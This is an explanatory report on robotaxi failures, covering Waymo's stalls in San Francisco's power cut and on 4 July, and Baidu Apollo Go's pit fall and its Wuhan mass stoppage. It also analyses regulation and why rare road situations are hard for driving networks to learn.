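The 70 or so agents serve all of Waymo's cities. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, they work at four centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. About half work in the United States, including the entire Event Response Team, which handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. Agents can answer only the types of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 may have been able to help with dark signals.

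After each request, the agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car. This helps in a local emergency, because agents who would normally help cars in Phoenix can help cars in San Francisco. It could also make passengers in Phoenix wait longer, though Waymo has not reported whether that happened in December.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that of seven companies, only Waymo had remote assistants overseas, and that those agents need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on them in an emergency. Their training is a fair concern, but their distance added almost nothing to the backlog, because the connection to the Philippines adds about a tenth of a second each way and cars were standing still for minutes.

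All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in. SFCTA reports that Waymo also declined to give the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars, although anyone could work it out from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), posted two weeks earlier. It would be more useful to know how many extra agents Waymo can bring in, and how fast. Waymo would not say when it would have more capacity. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed that remote operations need regulation.

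### What Waymo changed

Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced that it was giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January it could mark a blackout area for the whole fleet. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the March hearing that cars that meet dark lights in a marked area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

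This is a better fix than hiring more agents alone, because it prevents most of the requests. It also makes sense because a single signal that appears dark on an ordinary day might be a perception error, but during a neighbourhood-wide power outage the signal almost certainly is dark, so an agent has much less to confirm.

A dark junction isn't always a four-way stop. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and a car that no longer asks for confirmation must recognise and obey an officer by itself. The hand-signal recall later showed that Waymo's cars could fail to do this.

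Waymo also added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that its staff can act sooner. In December the alert would presumably have gone off around 5 p.m., nearly an hour before Waymo suspended service. The company gave its hotline staff more training, which should help them meet the state's 30-second limit for answering.

### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, crowds watched fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and afterwards traffic barely moved around the Presidio, a large park at the bridge's southern end. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars were Waymos. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours, but Clark's *Fourth Of July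 Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the total at only around a dozen. The evidence is much thinner than for the power cut, because Waymo has not published a count and The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026) still linked only to press reports in November.

Waymo confirmed to NBC Palm Springs (2026) that some of the cars stood still for so long that their batteries ran out. An electric car's computers, sensors and air conditioning stay on while it waits. If they drew 3 kilowatts and the battery had 12 kilowatt-hours left (both assumed figures), the battery would be flat after four hours. A remote assistant cannot help a car with a flat battery. Tow trucks had to get through the traffic to remove some of the cars.

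Two other Waymos drove over fireworks elsewhere in the city. A passenger, Rose Peterson, filmed one of them driving through a firework exploding in the middle of a junction. *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the other car was empty and caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either case. The cars may have treated the fireworks as harmless because they were small and light, as Cruise's cars may have treated the tape around fallen wires, but Waymo has not disclosed whether its cars detected the fireworks.

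The Waymos were not the only cause of the jam, since far more people drove to the show than the city had expected. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a letter to the city in which Uber blamed Waymo for several obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers there. Lurie's complaint is better evidence because he has generally supported the industry. He wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymos had struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks began, and had later stopped in traffic lanes and trapped Muni shuttles.

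### Did the December changes help in July?

The main December repair almost certainly made no difference on 4 July, because it applies to dark traffic lights inside a marked blackout, and accounts of that day mention no power cut. The new alert responds to questions about dark signals, so it probably would not have gone off either.

Waymo's broader promises, such as better emergency planning and closer work with the city, should have applied to the show. Clark attributes the jam partly to unexpected road closures, but according to Underscore SF, the city announced the show on 15 June and published a network of closures within days. Waymo had more than two weeks to put the closures on its map, send fewer cars to the Presidio and charge the ones it sent. It may have done some of this, but it has not explained its preparations. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had served other big events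 successfully, including World Cup matches.

Lurie wants companies to prove that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic before deploying them. A bill that followed both events in Congress would require emergency response plans and a 24-hour hotline for officials, according to KQED (2026). San Francisco already had a hotline in December, so the bill would do more good if it also limited waiting time.

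### One car and a whole fleet

A dark traffic light is only mildly unusual, and Waymo's cars could usually cross a junction where the lights were out. Engineers testing one car at one junction at a time might have found nothing wrong. The cars failed when hundreds of them needed help from the same small group of people at once.

Companies can plan fairly well for cars that get into trouble independently of one another. If a fleet sends an average of 100 requests for help per minute, chance alone makes the number vary by about its square root, 10, so it will rarely exceed 130. If the fleet grows tenfold, the average rises to 1,000 but the usual variation rises only to about 32, so the company needs proportionately less spare staff. Waymo told Markey that it sets staffing levels by tracking requests by city and time of day, which is a sensible method when requests are independent.

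This method fails during a power cut because every car in the area is affected at once. If the outage doubles the number of requests per car, the total doubles for a large fleet as well as a small one, and the extra requests exceed any normal reserve. The same problem arises with a fireworks crowd, or with a fault in a company's own system like the one that stopped Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan.

Stopped robotaxis also make the original problem worse. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, said they travel in a long line and, if the first doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Human drivers get stuck in jams too, but each can decide separately to turn round, mount a kerb or wave someone through, without all having to wait for an answer from the same office.

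The city's transport agency has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It is partly concerned about earthquakes, which could cause fires, break roads and cut phone connections at the same time. At the December rate, a fleet five times as large would have needed roughly 315 retrievals in one evening, and crews would have had to drive to each car through the same blocked streets.

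## A construction pit in Chongqing and a stalled fleet in Wuhan

On 6 August 2025 a car from Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, in south-western China, with a passenger inside. On the evening of 31 March 2026 about 100 of the service's cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, much as Waymo's had in San Francisco three months earlier. Nobody was hurt either time. Neither event has led to documents like Waymo's recall reports or San Francisco's filings, so most of what outsiders know comes from police statements, passengers and local newspapers.

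### The pit in Yongchuan

A robotaxi carrying a passenger ended up in a pit that workers had dug in a road for municipal works in Chongqing's Yongchuan district. The pit was three metres deep, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Bystanders lowered a wooden ladder, and the passenger climbed out unharmed but reportedly "confused" about how the car had got there.

The robotaxi's fall into the pit is well established. *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns*, a Reuters story by Mo, Le and Goh, describes videos of a white car with an Apollo logo at the bottom of what looked like a trench. Reuters confirmed the location of the videos but had no information on how the car got into the pit.

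The evidence about the barriers is weaker. A local shop owner told the Huashang Newspaper that the site had barriers and warning signs. The Standard attributes much the same description to "witnesses", who may include the shop owner. The accounts don't establish what the barriers were made of, whether they closed the whole width of the road, whether they were all in place when the car arrived, or whether the car hit one before it fell.

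Baidu did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. According to The Standard, it said that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without a "liability accident", presumably meaning one that was its car's fault. Neither Baidu nor the authorities in Chongqing appear to have published a cause for the fall by December 2026.

Several explanations fit the known facts. The car may have detected a light plastic barrier and driven through it because its software classified it as harmless, as Cruise's cars may have done with tape. It may have steered through an opening workers had left for their trucks, as Waymo's cars later did with gaps between freeway cones. Or someone may have moved a barrier.

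A remote operator could also have been driving the car. At Baidu's test base in Yongchuan, staff sit in pods with a steering wheel, gear lever and pedals, and take control when a driverless car gets into difficulty. No published account suggests that one of them was controlling this car, but if one was, the fall would not have been a failure of the driving system alone. Damage to the front bumper would show whether the car hit a barrier, and Baidu's records should show whether a person or the software was steering.

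### Why a hole is harder to detect than an object

An object on the road reflects lidar pulses back to the car before they reach the road surface. At a hole, the pulses pass over the near edge and hit the far wall or the bottom, but from a distance the near edge hides most of both. The table below shows how little a lidar would detect of a hole three metres long in the direction of travel. It assumes a sensor two metres above the road, with beams a tenth of a degree apart.

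| Distance to the hole | Beams that enter it | Depth of far wall in view |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 2 | 15 cm |
| 20 metres | 7 | 30 cm |
| 10 metres | 26 | 60 cm |

A barrier one metre high would catch about 14 beams at 40 metres. The two beams that enter the hole at that distance return points slightly below road level, which could equally come from a shallow dip. A car at 25 miles an hour needs about 17 metres to stop under firm braking, so it has to recognise the hole while only a few beams reach into it. The sensor could detect the bottom of a pit three metres deep only from within about two metres of the edge.

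The usual ways of processing lidar data can make this worse. Many programs first identify the road surface and then search for objects standing on it, so they can miss a hole. A collision check has the same weakness, because it tests whether something fills the space the car is about to enter, and the space above a pit is empty. Unless the system also checks that there is a road to support the wheels, it could rate the pit as the clearest part of the street.

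Cameras and radar don't help much in detecting pits. In a camera image, a pit can look like a shadow or fresh asphalt, and radar gets little reflection from a gap in the ground. Missing lidar points are a useful warning, but they also occur with puddles, wet black asphalt, and hill crests that hide the road beyond.

Engineers could program the car to compare the road's measured height with the height in its map, and to slow down wherever the surface is lower than expected or the sensors cannot find it. This would work better for a deep trench than for a pothole, which is shallow enough to fall within the map's errors. Baidu has not disclosed whether its cars make this comparison.

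Human drivers also have trouble seeing holes, especially at night, so road crews put barriers around them. If the barriers in Yongchuan closed the road, the car only had to recognise and respect them, and the difficulty of detecting the pit explains only why the car didn't stop after passing them. If the barriers left a gap, the car's last protection was its ability to detect the pit.

### People hit by robotaxis in Zhuzhou and Wuhan

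In the most serious Chinese case, a robotaxi run by Hello, the bicycle-sharing company, injured two people in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, on 6 December 2025. A video showed residents and police trying to lift the car off a person trapped underneath, according to Caixin Global's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025). An industry insider told Caixin that this might be the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury.

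OECD's *Robotaxi Accident in Zhuzhou Injures Two Pedestrians, Sparks Regulatory Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes both people as seriously injured pedestrians and the car as developed by Baidu. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weaker evidence than Caixin's reporting. Even if the car used Baidu's technology, nothing published links the Zhuzhou crash to a fault that could also have caused the fall in Chongqing.

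Unlike in the Cruise case, the public doesn't know whether the car detected the pedestrians or whether it moved after trapping one of them. The second question especially matters because another Hello car had failed to stop immediately after a collision the month before.

An earlier collision in Wuhan was much milder. In July 2024 an Apollo Go car started moving when its light turned green and touched a pedestrian who was reportedly crossing against the signal, according to ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*. Baidu said a hospital found no obvious external injuries. Many people on Chinese social media defended the car, but a green light does not make it safe to drive at someone who is still in the road. Pedestrians cross late often enough that a driving system should expect it.

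### The evening of 31 March in Wuhan

Wuhan's police began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped in the fast lanes of the city's elevated ring roads, which have no traffic lights. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to get passengers out, then towed the cars away. They had reached all the passengers by the early hours of 1 April, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

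Published counts range from about 80 cars to more than 100. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 were affected, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online. AP (2026) attributes the figure of more than 100 to the police statement, but other accounts of the statement give no number, so the officer is probably the original source. In July a commentary on 凤凰网科技 put the total at 80 to 100. Baidu has not published a count. AP reports that it had hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, so a sizeable share of the local fleet stopped.

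*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. Calls to customer service went unanswered, while the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers as compensation.

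FintecDaily quotes another passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out. A later report by 凤凰网科技 describes a different passenger who pressed the button repeatedly but was disconnected each time, and who needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. The mixed results suggest that too many people were calling at once, because a complete failure of the emergency line would have cut off everyone.

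The police reported no injuries, but several vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis, according to TechNode. Online videos also showed such collisions. At 80 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 100 metres to stop. On a fast road after dark, it can be hard to tell from that distance that a car with its hazard lights on is stationary. The stops were designed to reduce risk, but they seriously endangered the passengers and the drivers behind them.

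### What stopped the cars

The most common explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers and responded by making a minimal-risk stop. Baidu has not confirmed this. The table shows where the explanations come from:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Wuhan police | A "system failure", as a preliminary finding |
| Apollo Go's phone staff and the automated voice message | A network fault |
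| Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University | Probably a breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend system |
| Unnamed insider quoted by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet | A safety self-check made the cars stop |
| 凤凰网科技's July commentary | A lost cloud connection triggered the minimal-risk stop (no source given) |
| Baidu | No public account of the cause by early September 2026 |

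Zhu considered a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. The simultaneous stop is good evidence against separate faults in individual cars, but it doesn't rule out a software fault that all the cars shared, such as a bad update or an error that appeared at a particular time of day.

Lu's experience partly supports Zhu's view. After the emergency system finally responded, the car moved off the main carriageway, so its motors and steering still worked. Presumably enough of its sensors also worked for the car or a remote driver to find a safe place. The automated voice message and the successful emergency calls also suggest that at least some cars still had a mobile connection, unless those functions used a separate one. The fault may therefore have been in Baidu's servers rather than in the mobile network, though only Baidu's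 records could confirm this.

Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Losing a connection doesn't by itself stop a car from detecting traffic or following a lane. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could reach an exit two kilometres away in two minutes. Driving for that long without access to remote assistance is much less risky than standing in the fast lane for an hour or more.

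Stopping at once would be easier to defend if the cars couldn't identify the fault, because the server might also be sending them false map data or faulty instructions. Even then, they could use their own sensors to move to the edge of the road. Baidu advertises six tiers of response to failures, but the public doesn't know which of these the cars used in Wuhan or why so many cars stopped in traffic lanes.

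AP called the event the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China, though there had been smaller disruptions before. According to FintecDaily, several Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's streets and caused congestion in July 2024, and the service paused the following month because of a map fault.

### The permit freeze and the return to Wuhan

A few weeks after the stoppage, the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for level 4 cars. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and other agencies also required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

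The freeze also affected Pony.ai and WeRide, although their cars had not stopped. Regulators had some reason to include them, since they could not be sure how those cars would behave if they lost their servers. But they could have tested this in a few days by disconnecting some of each company's cars on a closed road. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China had resumed issuing permits by 23 July, so the freeze lasted about three months.

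Gioino contrasts China's quick response with the lack of a federal law on driverless cars in the United States. But China did worse on disclosure. Waymo published the number of its long stops within six weeks of San Francisco's power cut, though only after a judge had questioned its secrecy. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of the investigation there, but no report appears to have come out by December.

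Customer service staff had told Wang that Apollo Go was running again in Wuhan, but on 1 April the company confirmed that it had suspended service across the whole city. In July, 凤凰网科技 reported that most of the cars were parked under covers in remote car parks. By 3 August service had resumed in three outlying districts.

Industry insiders quoted by FintecDaily described this as a cautious partial return that avoided the crowded city centre. Keeping to quieter roads is sensible, because a car that stops there blocks fewer people and is less likely to be hit from behind. But like Waymo's interim remedies for floods, it restricts where the cars drive. The restriction is not evidence that a car would now pull over if it lost its connection, and Baidu has not disclosed what it changed.

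Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November 2026 that robotaxis are about ten times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). In its results that month, Baidu claimed "an excellent safety record" over more than 390 million kilometres of autonomous driving. Outsiders can't check Li's figure without public crash data. The figure would also be a poor guide to events like the one in Wuhan, since a mass stop that injures nobody hardly affects a measure based on injuries.

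### The new national standard

China's draft safety requirements for automated driving systems have since become a mandatory national standard. The government approved the final version on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the industry ministry's notice, republished by Legal Daily (2026). The standard covers level 3 and level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles.

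The standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. That is a demanding test in a case like Yongchuan, because such a driver would almost never go past barriers into a pit. The ministry's notice describes inspections of the company's safety procedures, its safety file for the vehicle, and the vehicle's behaviour on a track, on the road and in simulation.

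Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, explained its rule on minimal-risk stops in a Xinhua interview (2026). A level 3 car should move to the side of the road, out of traffic, before it stops. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, should reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. Sun described this as the goal of the manoeuvre, so the standard may allow exceptions, for example when the steering has failed. The cars that stopped in Wuhan's fast lanes did not meet this goal.

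A draft that the ministry opened for comment in June, as Xinhua reported, dealt more directly with lost connections. According to 凤凰网科技's July commentary, it required the driving system to control the car sensibly by itself if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. The ministry's notice on the final version does not mention this clause. The clause would be the most useful part of the standard for preventing another stalled fleet like Wuhan's, because the general rule on where to stop does not specifically require a car to cope without its servers.

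Inspectors could test the clause fairly easily by cutting a car's connection on a closed elevated road and checking where it stops. But testing one car would miss some of the problem in Wuhan, where passengers also waited because emergency calls failed and staff had to reach about 100 cars at once. To test that, inspectors would need to simulate the loss of a whole fleet and measure how long the last passenger waits for help.

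The draft revision of the road traffic safety law concerns the manufacturer's responsibility after something goes wrong. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) credits the stoppage with prompting the revision, but this is another AI-generated summary, and the stoppage may have been only one of several reasons. Xu Zhipeng, an analyst quoted by FintecDaily, expects investigators to rely increasingly on a car's records to establish whether the system was switched on, was within its operating domain, and recognised the danger. Such records could show whether the car in Yongchuan detected a barrier before falling.

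## Why rare situations are hard to learn, and what is being tried

A deep pit across a city street is so unusual that a driving network may have had no examples to learn from. Most human drivers have never seen one either, but they would normally avoid driving into it. Researchers call such rare events the "long tail" because a graph of how often each kind of event happens has a few common kinds at one end and a long, thin stretch of rare ones at the other.

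### A situation met once in a million miles

Suppose a fallen limb with a worker waving traffic around it occurs once every million miles of driving. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 77 years. If Waymo had about 2,100 cars in California in the third quarter of 2026, each drove roughly 172 miles a day and would encounter it about once in 16 years. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars would drive nearly 690,000 miles a day and encounter it about 21 times a month.

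The same calculation for other frequencies, and for the 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027, gives these results:

| The situation occurs | One car meets it | 4,000 cars meet it, per month | 20,000 cars meet it, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | every two months | 2,100 times | 10,300 times |
| Once in 1 million miles | every 16 years | 21 times | 103 times |
| Once in 100 million miles | every 1,600 years | 0.2 times | once |

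A large fleet collects examples of rare situations far faster than any one person, but it also has many more chances to fail. If a fleet encountered a tree limb about 20 times a month and mishandled it one time in ten, it would fail about twice a month.

Road-testing a repair is also slow. To show with 95% confidence that the cars now fail less than one time in ten, the fleet would need 29 successes in a row, which would take about six weeks. Showing that they fail less than one time in a hundred would take 299 successes in a row, or more than 14 months.

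### An object outside the categories

Engineers usually train a perception network on images or lidar scans in which people have labelled each object as a car, pedestrian, cyclist, cone or another category. For each new object, the network computes a score for every category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

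A network with only those four categories might be given an image of a limb whose upright branches look a little like a person on a bicycle. Suppose the limb scores 4 for cyclist, 1 for pedestrian, and 0 for cone and car. Softmax turns these scores into 92% for cyclist, 5% for pedestrian, and about 2% each for cone and car. The 92% means only that the limb resembles a cyclist much more than the other three. The later stages of the system may then predict that the "cyclist" will ride away, and the car may wait behind it.

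An extra category for "other" objects helps only partly, because the network has to learn that category from examples too. If most of the examples were bins and shopping trolleys, the network may still classify a tree limb as a cyclist.

Confidence can even rise as an object becomes less familiar. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that in a very common type of network, moving an input ever further from the training data in almost any direction pushes the confidence toward 100%, because the scores eventually grow in proportion to the distance. If the limb's scores doubled to 8, 2, 0 and 0, the figure for cyclist would rise from 92% to 99.7%. The proof shows that high confidence is poor evidence of familiarity, but it can't be used to predict how a network will classify a limb, because it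 concerns inputs more extreme than a real camera produces.

Engineers can calibrate the network's confidence scores so that detections scored at 99% are correct 99% of the time. But this is an average over test data that consist mostly of ordinary objects. If a well-calibrated network makes a million detections at 99% confidence, about 10,000 will be wrong, and those could include every unfamiliar object in the million.

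### What imitation leaves out

Planning networks learn largely by imitating people. Tesla, for example, trains its network on video of human driving, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). This works well for situations with plenty of recordings. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, calls the performance of such systems "brittle" in rare, dangerous situations, where examples are few and the network has learned little about cause and effect.

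Rare situations are hard to learn partly because training reduces the average error over all the recordings. If a situation makes up a millionth of them, a network that handles it badly has almost the same average error as one that handles it perfectly. Recordings also show what a driver did but not why. A driver who slows near some cones may be reacting to the cones, to a worker or to the brake lights ahead. A network that learns to follow brake lights will do well until its car is the first to arrive and there are none to follow.

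Careful drivers also leave few recordings of how to recover from a mistake, because they rarely make one, such as driving onto the wrong side of a row of cones. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the expected number of mistakes by a network trained to imitate drivers can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, with a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake each time. If it recovers from every mistake, it will make 0.03 mistakes on average. If its first mistake takes it somewhere the recordings don't cover, and every later decision is also wrong, the average is about 4.5, or 150 times as many.

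Engineers can avoid much of this worst case by letting the network drive in a simulator, where it gets into trouble and learns to get out. This training is called "closed-loop" because the network's actions change what happens next. "Open-loop" tests compare the network's proposed path with a recording that its actions can't change.

### Detecting something without naming it

Software can try to measure how unfamiliar an object is by comparing the network's internal description of it with those of the training examples, then flagging anything far from all of them. But this can cause many false alarms. If a car tracks 100 objects a mile and meets a truly unfamiliar obstacle once in 10,000 miles, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary object in 10,000 will raise 100 false alarms for each real obstacle, or one every 100 miles. Waymo's cars in California already get remote help about once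 in 200 miles, so sending every false alarm to the remote staff would triple their work.

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes, perhaps 20 centimetres on a side, and estimates whether each one is filled, without identifying the object. A tree limb three metres long and 40 centimetres thick fills about 60 cubes. Lidar measurements can supply the correct answers for training, so engineers can use ordinary driving data without asking people to label the objects.

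The planner still has to determine which filled cubes matter, since a cloud of steam can fill as many as a limb does. The Waymo that hit a pole in Phoenix had detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. Occupancy also gives little information about what the objects mean, so occupancy alone would not keep a car out of a coned-off lane or a pit.

Published tests on unfamiliar hazards are discouraging. In the Australian flood experiments, for example, a network recognised water well at the site where researchers had trained it but did far worse at the others. On public roads, robotaxis with lidar already get some protection by measuring which space is occupied, but their operators have not disclosed how many collisions this prevents.

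### More data and larger models

Waymo researchers tested how much a planning network improves with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The networks had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each received five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

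The error followed a power law, falling by about the same percentage with each tenfold increase in computing, although the curve began to flatten at the top of the range. The best way to use ten times as much computing was to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about one-fiftieth the size of language models that take the same computing to train, which makes them easier to run in a car.

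The researchers then let the networks drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the network caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also became rarer with more computing. Many researchers had doubted that better predictions on recordings would lead to better driving, and this controlled comparison is good evidence that they can.

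It is weaker evidence about unusual obstacles. The collection covers 5.6 million miles, so it would contain a once-in-a-million-mile situation five or six times. Collecting a thousand examples would take a billion miles. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that less interesting behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates the data. The networks also received a simplified scene of road lines, traffic lights and the movements of road users, so a fallen branch would apparently affect them only through how other drivers steered around it.

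NVIDIA's experiments suggest that the benefit of more data can shrink quickly. *Alpamayo-R1* varied only the number of video clips, keeping the network size and the number of training steps fixed. Increasing the number of clips from 100,000 to 500,000 cut the error by 13%, but increasing it to 2 million cut the error by less than 1% more. A larger network or longer training might have made better use of the extra clips.

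The choice of data may matter as much as the amount. In a 2024 study that Baniodeh and colleagues cite, Zheng and colleagues trained on 30,000 hours of driving and found significant gains from raising the share of rare scenarios. A fleet can also learn from the cars around it. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that ten miles of watching other road users were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. This could help with blocked roads, where a passing robotaxi may record a dozen people finding a way round. All these studies measured gains using recordings and simulators, not driverless cars on public roads.

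### Test sets of rare scenes

An average over ordinary driving hides poor performance in rare scenes, so researchers need tests made up only of such scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Waymo published. In a trial of the method for finding these scenes, hand-written rules and Google's Gemini model selected 6,888 miles from 6.39 million miles of driving. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30% of it, or 0.03% of the original distance.

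The published set has 4,021 scenes, each 20 seconds long, with video from eight cameras but no lidar. Its 11 categories include construction zones that close the road, and objects or debris in the road. The construction scenes can include people in uniform directing traffic, and the debris category also covers flooded roads. Together, the scenes would take up about one mile in every 3,300 driven, although particular kinds would be much less common.

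A rare scene may have several acceptable responses, so comparing a network's path with what one driver did can be unfair. The researchers asked trained raters to score three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A network that stays close enough to one of these paths gets that path's full score. At higher speeds, the margin three seconds ahead is one metre sideways and four metres along the road. Beyond that margin the score drops steeply. A network that is 1.5 metres to the side of a path with a score of 10 gets about 3.2 for that moment. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4.

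Xu and colleagues reported these scores for networks that outside teams had submitted:

| Network | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language model that reasons in words | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion (refines random paths step by step) | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Language model that reasons in words | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Language model that reasons in words | 7.56 |
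| Swin-Trajectory | Small network without language | 7.54 |

Poutine, the best network, reasoned in words, but another that did so scored almost the same as the small network without language. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, also notes that results on this test vary more among models that use language. Poutine may lead partly because its developers used the raters' score as the reward in training, while AutoVLA's developers rewarded closeness to the recorded path. That makes Poutine's score somewhat less convincing as a sign of general skill.

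The test is also open-loop, meaning it ends once the network has proposed a path. It can therefore show whether a network would stop for an officer, but not whether it would stay stopped. No one knows how a gain from 7.54 to 7.99 would affect collisions per mile, and Waymo has not shown that higher scores on this test lead to fewer failures on the road.

### Simulated rare events

A simulator can produce scenes that a fleet would take years to encounter. Waymo (2026) announced its newest tool for this, the Waymo World Model, in February. A world model is a network that generates what happens next in a scene, including how the scene changes when the car acts. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a huge and varied collection of video. Waymo then trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data.

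In simulation, engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move the other road users, or send the car along a different route from the one it originally took. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

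About two months after that announcement, a Waymo in San Antonio drove into a real flood. Waymo's ability to generate simulated floods doesn't mean it had taught the car to handle them. The company has not disclosed whether it had used flood scenes to train or test that car's software, so the incident doesn't show that the simulations failed.

Baidu announced a similar system, Apollo World, on 3 November 2026. Its simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians make their own decisions and respond to the robotaxi. In older simulators, the other cars usually follow set paths even when the robotaxi does something new, according to 魏帅's DoNews column *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026). Baidu's system can test complete trips as well as single manoeuvres, according to Lucia's *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (2026). A longer simulation could reveal errors that appear only after a car has first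 reacted correctly.

Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. Baidu equates this with about three years of testing by one car with a safety driver, according to Sia (2026), in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*. That assumes the car drives only about 90 kilometres a day. The simulator's daily maximum is about 62,000 miles, less than a tenth of what Waymo's fleet probably drives in a day. At that rate, random simulated driving would produce a once-in-a-million-mile situation only about every 16 days.

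The advantage of simulation is therefore that engineers can choose the scenes. If each test covered half a mile, the same daily distance would allow 124,000 versions of one lane closure, with different cones, lighting and traffic. Engineers could also start every test just before the hazard, where the car must choose how to respond.

A simulator is useful only if its errors don't mislead the car. Baidu lists physical accuracy among its criteria for a good world model, along with stability over long runs and fast responses. Accuracy is especially hard to achieve for unusual hazards, because the simulator too may have been trained on few real examples of them. Over real floodwater, lidar often returns no reliable points. If a simulator generated a solid surface there, a network could learn to rely on a signal it would not get on a real street.

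To simulate a rare scene, engineers also have to think of it or find something like it in their records. They can easily request an elephant, but a pickup being towed at an odd angle in a turning lane is harder to think of before it has caused a crash. Random variation can produce some of these combinations, but people or software still have to recognise which simulated failures could happen on real roads.

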